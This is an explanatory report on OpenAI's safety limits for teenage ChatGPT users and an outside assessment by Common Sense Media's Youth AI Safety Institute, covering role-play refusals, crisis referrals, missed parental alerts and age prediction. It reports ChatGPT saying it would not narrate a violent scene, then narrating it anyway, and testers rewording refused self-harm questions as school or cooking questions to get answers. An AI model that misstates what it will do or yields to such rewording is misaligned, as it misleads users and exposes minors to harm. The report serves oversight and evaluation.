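OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, gives the fullest account of the limits for teenagers. OpenAI built these limits into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, so the model itself is meant to apply them when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Safeguards outside the model also keep some sensitive content from teenagers.

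This arrangement works only if the model receives information about the user's age. In April 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a declared age had any effect on ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI now says that a declared age should affect the replies, and that it trains the model accordingly.

OpenAI tests the result in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, although the largest gains were not in sexual content. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, many of them based on real use, and warns that the scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also set the standards and ran the tests itself. The results are decent evidence that the newer model is better, but weaker evidence that it is good enough.

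### The October 2026 assessment

Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews entertainment and technology for families, published an outside assessment on 7 October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August, before the launch, and repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

In the first period the testers used paid accounts, some registered as age 13 and linked to a parent, others registered as age 17 and unlinked. They later added free accounts, other ages from 13 to 17, and a few accounts registered as age 19. The testers declared all the ages themselves and were never asked for proof.

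In the tests most relevant to the 2025 bug, ChatGPT refused every romantic and sexual role-play prompt in the set, both before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT was already refusing these prompts in July, before the launch, so ChatGPT for Teens cannot be the reason. The cause could be the April 2025 fix, a later model or the protections OpenAI described in October 2025, but the tests do not show which.

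The limit was less reliable when romance was only implied. ChatGPT refused when a tester wanted to kiss it, but answered as a partner when asked whether it was cheating. It also told testers that it would not role-play a violent scene, or would keep it non-graphic, and then narrated the scene anyway. The August rules forbid first-person violent role-play with teenagers even when it isn't graphic. These replies were not erotica, but they suggest that ChatGPT detects a plain request for sexual role-play more reliably than a scene that has already begun.

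### Missed alerts and crisis referrals

The Institute nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It doesn't average its scores, and a serious failure in one area can decide the rating. ChatGPT's main failure was in responding to teenagers in crisis. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a referral to outside help, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

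| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but the launch may not have caused it, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second period and some accounts may have changed models. The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice itself to be sound. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the period. Both results could be true, since OpenAI counted what real users saw, while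 the Institute repeated a fixed list of prompts.

Parental alerts did worse. Testers posing as teenagers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The Institute received four alerts in its other tests, all for accounts on which testers had discussed these subjects for weeks. It concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

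According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI objected that most of this testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it added this to a help page only after the exchange. The objection has some force, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so either factor could explain the four alerts. But the Institute found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. It did not say how many, and that number would do much to settle the dispute. In any case, parents would not expect a delay of several hours after linking an account.

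The testers also spent seven days trying to trigger age prediction on the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction fails altogether, but it does show that a child who lies about their age can spend at least a week outside the teen version, even if they reveal their real age in conversation.

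Other complaints concern how strict a control should be. Parents can set hours for Study Mode, which gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager can leave it during those hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI said it had designed the feature to be flexible.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News, and OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists the group among the organisations it works with. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses industry funding, including from companies whose products the institute evaluates, and states that the institute keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment and could propose factual corrections. If the money had influenced the rating, one would expect it to be milder.

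### How the assessment compares with the 2025 test

TechCrunch's test could prove that the protection failed, because one graphic reply was enough, but it was too small to show how often. The Institute ran a far larger test and repeated its prompts in two periods, so it could compare results over time and measure how often some kinds of reply occurred.

A run of refusals is harder to interpret than a failure. The 4,000 prompts covered many subjects, and only some of them concerned sex or romance. Suppose that 100 did, and that ChatGPT really failed on 3% of such requests, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure at all would be

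0.97^100 ≈ 0.05, or about one in twenty.

No failures in 100 prompts would make a failure rate much above 3% unlikely, but a 1% failure rate would still produce that result more than a third of the time. That result would make it very unlikely that a plain request for sexual role-play still usually succeeds, as it seems to have done in April 2025.

The assessment also did not repeat the earlier test. The Institute reported on role-play, but a teenager might ask for an erotic story instead. Its testers reworded refused questions about self-harm as a school project or a cooking question, but the Institute describes no similar attempt to get around the sexual limits. The assessment left out voice mode, image generation and group chats, and used only accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 19-year-olds' accounts could have provided the adult comparison missing in 2025, but the testers used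 them to study age prediction.

### Should teenagers have a version of their own?

Most experts who commented at the launch wanted proof before they would trust the product. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who advises the Institute, called separate experiences for minors "the right direction" but asked how often the safety systems fail and how many families had linked accounts. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI faced "no accountability mechanism" and asked how many chats its employees review each day. In *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, So (2026) reports that Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which represents bereaved families, called for independent testing.

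Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the eating-disorder alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents involves the family. That is a good argument for the alerts, provided they arrive. After the assessment, Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could show that the protections work (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

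In July, OpenAI had argued against keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The figure shows that teenagers find it useful, but many of the same teenagers may also turn to it for company or advice in a crisis, where the protections look weakest.

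The Youth AI Safety Institute's own tests provide a stronger argument for a protected version for teenagers. If OpenAI turned away everyone who declared an age under 18, many teenagers would probably enter an earlier birth year, and age prediction might leave them in the adult version for a week or more, without the limits on sexual role-play that currently seem to work. The Institute proposes treating every user as a minor until they prove otherwise, and keeping minors out until OpenAI has dealt with the risks. That would stop teenagers from reaching the adult version with a false birth year, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to verify their age or lose access to ChatGPT.
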